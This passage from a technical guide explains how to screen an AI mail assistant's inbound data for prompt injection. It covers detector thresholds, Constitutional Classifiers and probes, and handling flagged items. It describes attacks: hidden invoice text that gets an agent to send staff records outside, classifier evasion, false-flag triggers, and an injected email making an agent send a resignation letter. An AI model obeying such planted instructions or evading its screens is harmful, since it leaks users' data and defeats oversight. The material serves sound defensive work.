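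The same question comes up when several detectors judge one item. TrueFoundry's gateway blocks a whole request if Prompt Shields finds an attack in any document in it. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to separate judgements of a conversation. (Lan and Kaul's system of the same name is unrelated.) A language model checks what the user is really asking for, whether the user is claiming authority to unlock an answer, and whether the conversation is escalating towards something harmful. It then checks the protected model's reply. Any check can block the exchange, because averaging the results could hide a single strong warning.

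This system let through 14% of 50 jailbreaks written by people, compared with 38% for Llama Guard 3. But it refused 8% of 120 harmless prompts, compared with 3% for Llama Guard 3, and needed three or four model calls per turn. If any detector can raise the flag, each one adds its own false alarms. Przymus and colleagues found the same when they pooled all their detectors, which together flagged 32 of the 51 hostile reports. They warn that the extra false positives may make the combination impractical.

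### Why most flags are false, and how a second stage helps

With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the mail assistant's screen raises 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones a day, a precision of 0.9%. If b is the share of items that are hostile, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

With b = 0.0001, even raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate by 90% instead would increase precision to 8.3%.

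A second detector that checks only the flagged items can reduce false flags with little extra computation. For example, it might keep 95% of the true flags but only 2% of the false ones.

| | Hostile items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | about 86 | about 200 | about 30% |

Overall recall falls from 90% to 85.5%, because the second stage wrongly clears about four or five real attacks. In return, a person reviewing the flags would find about one real attack in every three or four items, instead of one in 112. The second stage can also be slow and expensive per item, because it handles only 10,089 items. At the price Przymus and colleagues paid for o4-mini, checking them would cost about $27 a day.

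The calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. The 2% must hold for harmless items that the first stage has wrongly flagged, which are probably harder to classify than ordinary mail. If both detectors rely on the same features, such as an urgent tone and a request for data, the second might keep 20% of the false flags. About 2,000 false flags would then remain, and precision would be 4%. The company should therefore measure the second stage on items that the first has flagged, not on a fresh sample of mail.

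A second stage of this kind can't catch attacks that the first stage missed. To catch more attacks, the company has to lower the first stage's threshold and send more items to the second. Suppose a lower threshold gives the first stage a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The same second stage would then leave about 92 true flags and 1,000 false ones, and o4-mini would cost about $134 a day.

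### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of such a system, which it built to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, rather than injections. The mail assistant's builders can use the design, but the published catch rates don't apply to hostile invoices.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category, and software varies them by translating, rephrasing and adding known jailbreak techniques. The researchers then use these examples and a large stock of harmless text to train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones because they teach the classifiers to let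 ordinary chemistry questions through. When a new kind of attack appears, the developers can add it to the list and generate new examples for retraining.

After each token, the output classifier gives a new score estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If a score crosses the threshold, the answer stops. Later tokens can't reverse this, so the researchers gradually shifted the classifier's training from using each separate score to using the highest score so far.

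Paid testers attacked an early version for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that gets the model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions. But that version was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of a set of new automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own training. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The testers never attacked this later version, so their results are weak evidence of how well it would resist them.

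A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that attackers had found two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer text so that the input classifier missed it, or get answers that looked harmless without the question. The researchers therefore replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier" that checks the question and answer together. This took 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce that.

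Their next system had two stages. A small classifier, about a third the size of the main one, checked every exchange and passed about 10% of the traffic to the main one. Because it checked everything, the small classifier used about 77% of the total compute, so any further large saving had to come from reducing the first stage's compute.

They did this with a linear probe. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The probe adds very little computation, since the model already computes the activations. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

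A probe that reacts to every token will sometimes jump at a harmless word. During training, the researchers therefore averaged its scores over 16 tokens, and in use they keep a running average. They also had to deal with the fact that each training label covers a whole conversation. A conversation that ends in a harmful answer may open with a perfectly harmless question, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat that opening as suspect. Their solution weights the training error at each position t by

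w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s))

where z is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions s in the conversation. Positions with a high score dominate the training and harmless openings count for very little. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a heavy penalty, as it should, because in use a single flag would stop the answer.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system judges those exchanges by a weighted average, 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe and the classifier estimate the same thing by different means, so averaging cancels some of their errors. Guida and colleagues' objection to averaging applies to a different case, in which each check looks for a separate warning sign and one strong signal should be enough. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed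 less closely with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. This is some evidence that mixing types of detector brings a company closer to the independence assumed in the mail assistant's arithmetic.

The table compares the four versions. A serious hole is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

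| Version | Computing cost of the screen | Serious holes found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large saving in compute is well measured, but the gain in security is less certain. At the rate found for the version with two classifiers in sequence, 198,000 attempts would turn up one or two holes, so finding one in the probe version doesn't show that it is safer. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that experts outside the testing programme broke the two-classifier version, though with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version's refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38 percentage points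 reported in 2025, but slightly above the rates of the two versions before it.

The mail assistant's company could build a probe only if it ran the model itself or its supplier gave it access to the activations. If it rents a model over the internet without that access, its first stage would have to be something like Prompt Guard 2 plus rules about hidden text, with a language-model judge as the second stage.

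### From costs to a threshold

Lowering a threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on what each kind of error costs. Let M be the cost of missing a hostile item, F the cost of flagging a harmless one and p the probability that a particular item is hostile. Passing the item on costs p·M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)·F. The screen should flag the item when the first amount is larger, which means when

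p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does, on average, 2,000 times as much harm as a false flag, the screen should flag any item with more than a 0.05% chance of being hostile. A miss does less harm on average than a successful attack, because some injections that get past the screen don't work on the model. If half of them work, the average miss does half as much harm as a successful attack.

A detector's score is rarely the same as p. Developers often train classifiers on sets with roughly equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples. On such a set, a well-calibrated score of 0.5 means that the text is equally typical of both groups. In the mail assistant's traffic, where one item in 10,000 is hostile, an email with that score has a 0.01% chance of being an attack. For that chance to reach 0.05%, the email has to be five times as typical of hostile items as of harmless ones, which corresponds to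 a score of 0.83.

In practice, it's easier to try several thresholds on labelled data and add up the harm from errors at each one. Suppose the mail assistant's detector performs as follows, with harm measured in multiples of the harm from one false flag.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Daily misses | Daily false flags | Daily cost if a miss costs 200 | If 2,000 | If 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
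| High | 70% | 0.1% | 30 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 61,000 | 301,000 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 10 | 9,999 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 110,000 |
| Low | 97% | 5% | 3 | 49,995 | 50,600 | 56,000 | 80,000 |

Each of the three thresholds gives the lowest total cost at one of the three costs of a miss. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 20 more attacks and adds about 9,000 false flags, or about 450 for each extra attack caught, so it is worthwhile if a miss costs more than 450 times as much as a false flag. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one adds about 5,700 false flags for each extra attack caught.

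A rough estimate of the damage from a stolen staff list is enough, because the company only needs to know whether the ratio is below 450, between 450 and 5,700, or above 5,700. The ratio also depends on what the screen does with a flag. If a first-stage flag only triggers a second check that costs a fraction of a cent, F is tiny and the threshold should be low. Cunningham and colleagues set their first threshold this way, low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. If a flag withholds an email from the employee who needs it, F is much larger.

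Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms, tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit was that the pair could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. With this method, they didn't have to estimate how much harm a missed jailbreak would do, which would be hard for something like help with a chemical weapon.

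A language-model judge that answers yes or no also has a threshold, set by the wording of its prompt. AlignmentCheck's prompt includes the instruction "When in doubt, assume the action is not misaligned". This reduces false alarms but also lowers recall, and a company that protects more sensitive data could reverse it. After changing the wording, the developers have to measure both rates again because they can't calculate the effect in advance.

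These measurements need more harmless samples than people tend to expect. Ali and colleagues note that if a detector flags none of 100 harmless samples, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.95%, at the usual 95% confidence. This bound is the f that solves (1 − f)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of samples. The mail assistant's company would need 299 harmless emails with no false flag to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 15,000 to show that the two stages together stay below 0.02%. A random sample of 15,000 emails would probably contain one or two real attacks, so someone has to check whatever the screen flags.

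The samples also have to be independent. Ali and colleagues' screen refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which puts the upper bound on its false refusal rate at 1.03% if each plan counts separately. But they had generated all 288 from three templates, and if only the templates count, the bound rises to 63%. Fifteen thousand emails would be just as uninformative if most were copies of the same few newsletters, so the company should draw its sample from many senders, languages and types of file.

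## Deciding what happens to flagged data

The mail assistant's two detection stages leave about 286 items flagged each day. About 86 are attacks and 200 are ordinary mail, but nobody knows yet which are which, so whatever the company does with flagged items affects both groups.

### Six possible actions

| Action | What the company loses if the flag is false | What remains at risk if the flag is true |
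|---|---|---|
| Block the item, and in some systems end the task | The item, and sometimes the whole task | Little from this item, though the attacker can send another |
| Sanitise it | Any harmless text that goes with the suspicious part, such as an account number | Whatever the sanitiser overlooks |
| Replace it with a summary or an error message | The details, or the whole content | An instruction or false fact that survives in the summary |
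| Quarantine it for review | Time, until a reviewer releases it | A leak from the store, or a reviewer's mistake |
| Pass it on with reduced permissions | Any step that needs the missing tools | Harm that the agent can do with its other tools, including a false answer |
| Ask the user | The user's time and attention | A user who approves without looking closely |

A company can combine these actions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how its Gemini assistant does this. If classifiers find malicious instructions in all the emails or files a request draws on, the system blocks Gemini's response. If they find them in only some, the system filters out the unsafe content, and if they find none, it leaves the response unchanged.

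When users attack the model directly, the company can act against the sender as well as the message. Anthropic suggests warning users who keep triggering refusals and considering whether to limit or ban them. Banning outside senders is riskier, since an attacker who forges a supplier's address could get the real supplier banned.

### What blocking costs

Much of the evidence on these actions comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the test suite that Meta's team used for its detectors. It simulates an office with email, calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. The agent gets ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, while the attacker has other goals, such as obtaining a security code. The software plants each attack where a third party could write, such as in an email or on a web page.

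AgentDojo pairs every task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The first version had 97 tasks and 27 goals, which made 629 pairs. After each run, ordinary code checks, for instance, whether money has moved to the wrong account. AgentDojo doesn't use a language model for this because an attack that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used a later version with 949 security tests to compare several defences for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team, from the software company ServiceNow, the Canadian research institute Mila and two universities, developed two of the defences: a "Sanitizer", which cleans every tool result before the agent reads it, and a "Minimizer", which trims what the agent sends to its tools.

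| Defence | Tasks solved without attack | Tasks solved under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Blocking detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Trimmer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Cleaner | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Cleaner and trimmer | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The blocking detector halved the number of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute this to the detector's many false positives. The detector, a small classifier from the company ProtectAI, checks every tool result and aborts the agent if it flags anything, so the chance of wrongly ending a task grows with the number of results. With five results per task and independent errors, a false-positive rate of 13% per result would be enough to lose half the tasks.

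The same detector reduced task completion even more on other test suites. On τ-bench, a suite of longer conversational tasks, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that it cut the share of tasks solved when there was no attack from 51.7% to 6.9%. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that on another suite, AgentDyn, two agents each solved 1.7% of their tasks with the detector, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence.

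Blocking disrupts much less legitimate work when the detector is better. In Meta's replay of recorded AgentDojo runs, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model lowered task completion by only 0.7 percentage points. But even a good detector causes trouble if one flag ends a long task. Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to go through 40 emails, and the assistant aborts whenever the first stage flags one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would needlessly abandon about 33% of such requests.

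Aborting also wastes work when the flag is right. The employee with the hostile invoice still needs the assistant to process the other invoices, and a single hostile email would prevent that. Anthropic's guide instead recommends replacing the flagged content with an error or a stripped summary, so the assistant can skip that invoice and continue.

An error message should be fixed text written by the company, with nothing copied from the flagged item. A summary keeps more of the useful content but is riskier, because the model that writes it has to read the attack. For invoices, the company could limit the summary to a few fields, as with the helper's summaries of attachments, and have ordinary code check that each field contains only a number or a date.

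### Cleaning the text and trimming what goes out

The cleaner is a language model that receives the user's task and the tool result. It is prompted to remove any injection that would make the agent do something unrelated to the task, and to return the rest in the original format. It also reports what it removed and whether the original was safe. There is no separate detector, so the cleaner rewrites every result, including harmless ones.

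The agent completed more tasks under attack with the cleaner than with no defence because the cleaner removed the hostile instruction but left the bill or email the agent needed. The trimmer acts before the tool call. It receives the user's task, a description of the tool and the data the agent wants to send, and passes on only what the tool needs. This can stop a hijacked agent from including private data in an outgoing message.

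The trimmer sometimes changed data that the agent needed. In one test, the agent was looking up the prices of four hotels. The trimmer replaced their names with famous hotels such as the Ritz Paris and the Savoy, on the grounds that the user wanted highly rated ones. On AgentDojo, adding the trimmer to the cleaner lowered the task completion rate by almost 16 percentage points. It did not measurably improve security, because the cleaner alone had already reduced attack success to zero. The trimmer could still be useful against attacks that the cleaner misses.

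With the cleaner running and no attack, the share of tasks solved was 74.1% according to the main table but 67.7% according to an appendix, so cleaning every result lowered it by either 9 or 15 percentage points. Cleaning also increased the total time for the AgentDojo tasks without attacks from 511 seconds with no defence to 1,697 seconds.

The mail assistant's company could save time by cleaning only flagged items, but then it couldn't expect the paper's 0% attack success rate, because the 14 or 15 attacks a day that its detectors miss would never reach the cleaner.

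Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the cleaner had no false positives, but their appendix contains two. In one, the cleaner flagged a genuine car-rental bill as unsafe. In the other, a banking tool returned the user's own account number, and the cleaner deleted it because it didn't match the landlord's account in the user's request. The prompts in these examples were stricter than the standard prompt published in the paper, which may explain the contradiction.

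Invoices are hard to clean because genuine ones also contain instructions, such as to pay a certain amount into a certain account by a certain date. A cleaner has to keep those and remove any that don't belong, such as a request for the staff list. It may also miscopy something while rewriting the text. The company should therefore use ordinary code to compare every amount and account number in the cleaned version with those in the original, and send the invoice to a person if any are missing or different.

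Simpler sanitisers that delete certain characters have a similar problem. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this approach against attacks that imitate the markers separating one piece of data from another. Deleting the characters made attacks succeed less often, but it also made the agents much less useful, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters.

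The cleaner does not stop every attack, despite the 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tailored their attacks to the defence, 30% succeeded in the Slack setting. In another test, the cleaner identified an encoded instruction as dangerous but decoded it instead of deleting it, and the agent then followed the plain English version. A screen should therefore run its detectors again on sanitised text.

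### Why 16.3% remained on Agent Security Bench

Agent Security Bench, another public test suite, has 400 tests. With GPT-4o, the cleaner lowered the attack success rate on it from 68.8% to 16.3%, but the share of tasks solved without an attack also fell by about 9 percentage points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to the benchmark's scoring, which counts an attack as successful whenever the agent calls one of the attacker's tools, even if the tool does something harmless. Several of these tools return ordinary-looking text, so the cleaner has nothing to remove.

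The benchmark also adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection without the agent choosing them, which the researchers criticise. When they let the agent choose its own tools, attack success with the cleaner fell to 2.6%. The original 16.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often attackers would do real harm, but it does show a limit of cleaning. A cleaner that removes suspicious sentences can't stop an agent from using a dangerous tool whose output looks normal.

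### Reducing permissions

A company can also let the agent read a flagged item but take away the tools an attacker would need. The tool filter in AgentDojo restricts tools for every task. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model selects the tools that the user's request requires. For example, an agent that only has to summarise emails gets no tool for sending them. This works when the attacker needs a tool that the user's task doesn't, but in 17% of AgentDojo's tests, the tools required for the task were also enough for the attack.

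Studies disagree about how much work the filter prevents. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) found no loss on 76 tasks in AgentDojo's published logs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results show a loss of about 10 percentage points, and *NOMOS* (2026) reports 20.8. The filter has to choose the tools before it is clear what the task will involve, so the loss probably depends on how predictable the tasks are.

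*NOMOS* also tested a gate that checks each tool call against a written policy when the agent makes it. The gate stopped every attack but lowered the task completion rate by 8.3 percentage points. The test had only 16 harmless tasks, each run three times, so the difference between the gate and the tool filter is two tasks.

The mail assistant could keep its normal tools until it reads a flagged item, then lose the ability to send mail outside the company, open links, save notes and search staff records. The restriction has to last as long as the flagged text remains in the model's input. If the software restored the tools for the employee's next request without clearing that text, the assistant could still follow the attacker's instruction.

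Data can also leak through a permitted destination. Anthropic allowed its office agent, Cowork, to contact the company's own servers, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now checks whose credentials each request carries as well as where it is going. The mail assistant's company should likewise check whether an approved file-sharing service would let the assistant share files with strangers.

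### Asking the user

Google's Gemini asks for confirmation before some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events. This leaves the decision with the user, who knows what they wanted, but people get used to clicking "yes". Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests became more frequent. If employees using the mail assistant approved the same share of the 86 flagged attacks, about 80 would get through. The real number could be lower, since most Claude Code requests were presumably harmless.

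A question to the employee should name the specific action awaiting approval. "Send the staff list to this outside address?" is better than "This invoice may be unsafe. Continue?" because the employee can recognize an action they never requested, but can't see the hidden text in an invoice that looks normal. The company should also ask rarely. Anthropic cut permission requests by 84% by confining Claude Code to a restricted environment where most actions needed no approval.

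### Choosing an action

The best action depends on how likely the item is to be hostile and what the agent could do after reading it. Suppose withholding a harmless email does 1 unit of harm, and passing on a hostile one with full permissions does 2,000 units on average. With reduced permissions, passing on a harmless email does 0.2 units of harm, because some tasks stall, and passing on a hostile one does 50, because the agent may still give a false answer.

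| Chance that the item is hostile | Pass on normally | Reduce permissions | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9%, after a flag from the first stage | 18 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 30%, after flags from both stages | 600 | 15 | 0.7 |

With these figures, reducing permissions is the best choice up to a probability of about 1.6%, and withholding is better above that. The figures for harm are invented, but the pattern holds as long as reduced permissions inconvenience people less than withholding does and still leave some risk.

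For the mail assistant, this leads to the following rules.

| Detectors' result | Agent can only answer the employee | Agent can also change files or save notes | Agent can also send data out or read sensitive records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage flags the item and the second clears it: about 1 in 2,200 is hostile | Pass on | Pass on, but save no notes based on it | Pass on, but ask before anything leaves the company |
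| Both stages flag it: about 3 in 10 are hostile | Sanitise and mark the gap | Replace with a few checked facts | Quarantine |
| Both stages flag it, and the suspicious passage is hidden from human readers: probably almost all are hostile | Quarantine | Quarantine | Quarantine, and end the task if the model has already read the item |

The company can treat a flagged item more leniently if it takes tools away from the agent. An email that the screen would quarantine during an invoice run could be sanitised and passed to an assistant that can only write a summary for the employee. The screen therefore needs a list of the agent's current tools as well as the detectors' scores.

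### Running a quarantine

A quarantine also has to keep hostile text away from the security team's own AI tools. Anthropic's staff were discussing a working attack prompt in a chat when they realised that some of the company's agents could read the thread. They added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would let them notice if an agent picked up the prompt but wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

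The mail assistant's quarantine should be a separate store that no agent has credentials for. The company also has to keep it out of document search, backups that agents can search, and the ordinary logs. For each item, the store keeps the original file, the normalised text, the source label, the detectors' results and the task that was waiting for it. The store should also add a canary, and the screen should check for that canary in everything going to a model.

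Only a few reviewers need access to the store of flagged items. Their viewing tool should show each item as plain text, including hidden passages, with links and scripts disabled. They shouldn't paste the text into email, chat or an AI assistant, because doing so would repeat Anthropic's problem. To discuss an item, they can refer to it by its number.

A security analyst can judge whether a passage is meant to direct the assistant, but may not know whether a supplier normally asks for staff contacts, so the analyst should be able to consult someone from the department that deals with the sender. If all 286 items flagged each day went to quarantine, reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 9.5 hours, slightly more than one person's working day. Reviewing everything the first stage flags would take 336 hours a day, or the work of 42 people. A quarantine is therefore practical only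 after a second stage or some other step has removed most of the false flags.

The reviewer can release the item unchanged, release a sanitised version, restrict it to human use, or confirm it as an attack. A release should apply only to that exact file, which the software can identify by a digital fingerprint, and not to the sender's later messages. The released text keeps its label as outside email, so the assistant still doesn't treat it as an order from the company. The software must also record the release, or the detectors will flag the same file again when it returns to the pipeline.

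The company needs time limits for reviewing and keeping flagged items. For example, it might require a decision on invoices within four working hours, delete its copies of harmless items after seven days, and keep confirmed attacks for 90 days so that the maintainers can study them. Legal duties or an investigation may require other periods. When a review deadline passes, the software should send the item to another reviewer. It should not release the item automatically, because an attacker could then get data through when reviewers are too busy to check it.

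### The harm done by wrong flags

Silent removal can do more damage than an obvious block. Suppose an employee asks which invoices are due this week, and the screen has wrongly removed one. If the assistant lists the others without mentioning the gap, the employee will think the list is complete and the company may pay late. With about 200 false flags a day, some will affect answers like this.

The screen should leave a visible marker wherever it removes something, as Google does when it replaces a dangerous link in Gemini's summaries with "suspicious link removed". Both the employee and the assistant need this marker. When the ServiceNow and Mila team's cleaner deleted the user's account number, it returned an empty result. An assistant can't tell from an empty result whether the bank has no number on file or the screen removed it, and it might guess the number.

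Some attackers may cause false flags on purpose to get honest content blocked. Zhang, Xiong and Mao found in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) that about 30 characters of harmless-looking text could make Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of users' requests. Their attacker had the classifier's parameters, which Meta publishes, and could change the template that a user's software adds to every request. A stranger who writes to the mail assistant normally can't change that template, so putting such text in an email would block only that email.

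The damage spreads if other content includes the trigger. Colleagues may quote the email in their replies, or the assistant may save part of it in a note that loads every morning. A stranger could also post the trigger as a comment on a supplier's price page and get the whole page blocked. Screening comments separately from the rest of the page lets the screen remove the comment and keep the prices.

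Attackers can also overload a language-model judge. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that made a judge take up to 148 times as long. They found that capping its reasoning only forced a choice between letting attacks through and blocking legitimate work.

### One invoice from flag to payment

Invoice 4471, the supplier's email with the hidden request for staff records, arrives at 8:40. The screen extracts the text and records that one paragraph is invisible in the mail program. Both the first stage and the language-model judge flag the email. An employee has asked the assistant to deal with the morning's twelve invoices, and for that task it can search company records and send mail. Under the company's rules, the email goes into quarantine.

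The assistant receives a fixed message saying that the screen has withheld one item for review and that the assistant must not guess its contents. It processes the other eleven invoices. The screen's software then adds a line about the missing invoice to the assistant's answer, so the employee learns of it even if the assistant fails to mention it.

At 9:30 an analyst opens the item and finds the hidden paragraph. The email contains an attack, but the invoice itself may still be genuine, so the analyst asks the accounts department to phone the supplier, using the number in the company's records rather than the one in the email. The supplier confirms the invoice number, amount and bank account, and discovers that an intruder in its mailbox added the paragraph before the email went out.

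The accounts department enters the supplier's name, invoice number, amount and due date in a new record. The analyst releases that record to the assistant, which files it, and the department pays the invoice into the bank account it already had on file. Releasing the email with the paragraph deleted would have been quicker, but the intruder might have changed something else in it.

If both detectors had missed the email, a check on the outgoing message could still have protected the staff records. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a system that checks the destination of a payment or shared file just before the agent acts. The destination must match the user's request or structured data from the agent's tools, and the system excludes values that an attacker could have written. No attack using AgentDojo's standard wording succeeded against it. A similar check on the mail assistant would have stopped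 the message, because the outside address appeared only in the hidden paragraph.

The original email stays in quarantine for 90 days. The analyst also gives the screen's maintainers access to it so they can check whether the detectors would have flagged the same request without the hidden formatting, which made this attack easy to catch.

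## Finding holes in the screen and choosing where to fix them

The maintainers copy invoice 4471 into a test mailbox, make its hidden paragraph visible and ask a test copy of the assistant to process it. Neither detector flags the email. In 7 of 20 runs, the assistant looks up the test's fake staff records and sends them to the outside address. So the screen caught the original attack only because the sender had hidden the text. The maintainers now have to work out how serious this hole is and whether to fix it in the screen or elsewhere.

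### Where reports come from

A company's own testers know how the system works and can try things that outsiders may not, such as deceiving colleagues. In one such test, an Anthropic employee unknowingly ran a hostile prompt. According to Anthropic, its detectors and training had nothing unusual to catch because the request came from the user. But internal testers can overlook the same problems as the designers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several flaws in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic lists that stage among the risks it had missed.

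Outside researchers often examine a whole product and find ways to combine several small weaknesses. The start-up Aim Security spent about three months examining Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim found a way for a stranger's email to make Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking anything. Copilot's built-in protections didn't stop it. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss says Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and that Microsoft tried a fix in April but found more problems in May. Aim published its findings on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the fixes to May and reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

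Aim published only after the full repair, hoping to alert other vendors with similar flaws. The delay protected Copilot's users but left those vendors without a warning for about five months. The mail assistant's maintainers should test their own system for the same weakness on the day a disclosure becomes public, because attackers can read it too.

A company can also pay outsiders to attack a particular component, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers. Researchers need to know which results count. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws often depend on chance and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. The mail assistant's disclosure policy could accept reports of any outside email that makes the assistant act against an employee's wishes, even if the email works only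 one time in 20.

Production logs show what real attackers are trying, although a successful attack can look like routine work. The logs become more useful after someone reports a hole. The original emails are usually still in employees' mailboxes, so the maintainers can search them for requests like the one in invoice 4471 to find out whether anyone has already exploited the hole.

A company can test its system against known attacks with an open-source scanner such as garak, which Nvidia maintains. Garak's probes send attacks to the system, its detectors check the replies for signs of success, and it compiles a report. The mail assistant's maintainers would have to connect garak so that the attacks arrive as emails, because sending them as an employee's messages would test the wrong path. A scanner is easy to rerun after every change, but a clean report is weak evidence that the system can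 resist attacks the scanner doesn't include.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes an attacker that OpenAI built to search for new attacks on the agent in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever succeeded.

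The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which simulates how the browser agent would respond and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses these to revise the draft and can repeat the process several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has more information to learn from than outside attackers do.

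OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the attacks it was looking for take many steps. An attacker trying to make the agent transfer money may not find out whether a draft worked until the end of a long task, and reinforcement learning can handle such late and infrequent feedback. The method also resembles the way human attackers adapt to what they see.

The attacker found what OpenAI calls a new class of prompt injections. Some led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

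OpenAI then trained the agent to ignore such instructions, prioritizing attacks that still worked, and released the retrained version to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to improve the defenses around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's input. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can have the attacker imitate that technique and repeat the process.

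OpenAI's post doesn't say how many attacks the automated attacker found, or give the attack success rate before or after the update. It is good evidence that an automated attacker can find holes people have missed, but it doesn't show how many remain. Even a large improvement against this attacker could overstate the gain in security, because OpenAI trained the agent on that attacker's attacks and a different attacker might try others. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* isn't independent confirmation, because its account of the update relies on OpenAI's post.

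Most companies can't afford to train an attacker. The mail assistant's maintainers could get part of the benefit by having an ordinary language model write variations on a known attack and run them against the test copy.

### From a report to a confirmed hole

The maintainers first have to reproduce the attack, which is harder than with most software because a model may obey an instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. If an attack works with probability s, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails in all of n runs is

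(1 − s)^n

The maintainers shouldn't dismiss a reported attack because their first few attempts to reproduce it fail. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, and they would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

They also shouldn't ignore a hole just because attacks through it rarely succeed. Anthropic reports that on a public prompt injection test from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts. Anyone who knows an employee's address can make 100 attempts on the mail assistant by sending 100 emails.

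The quarantine store already holds the file, its source label and the detectors' results. The record of a hole should add the versions of the screen and the model, the thresholds, the assistant's tools, and how many times the attack was run and how many times it succeeded. The model version matters because a supplier can replace the model, and an attack may then stop working even though nobody has fixed the hole. The attack stays in quarantine, and the maintainers' task list refers to it only by number.

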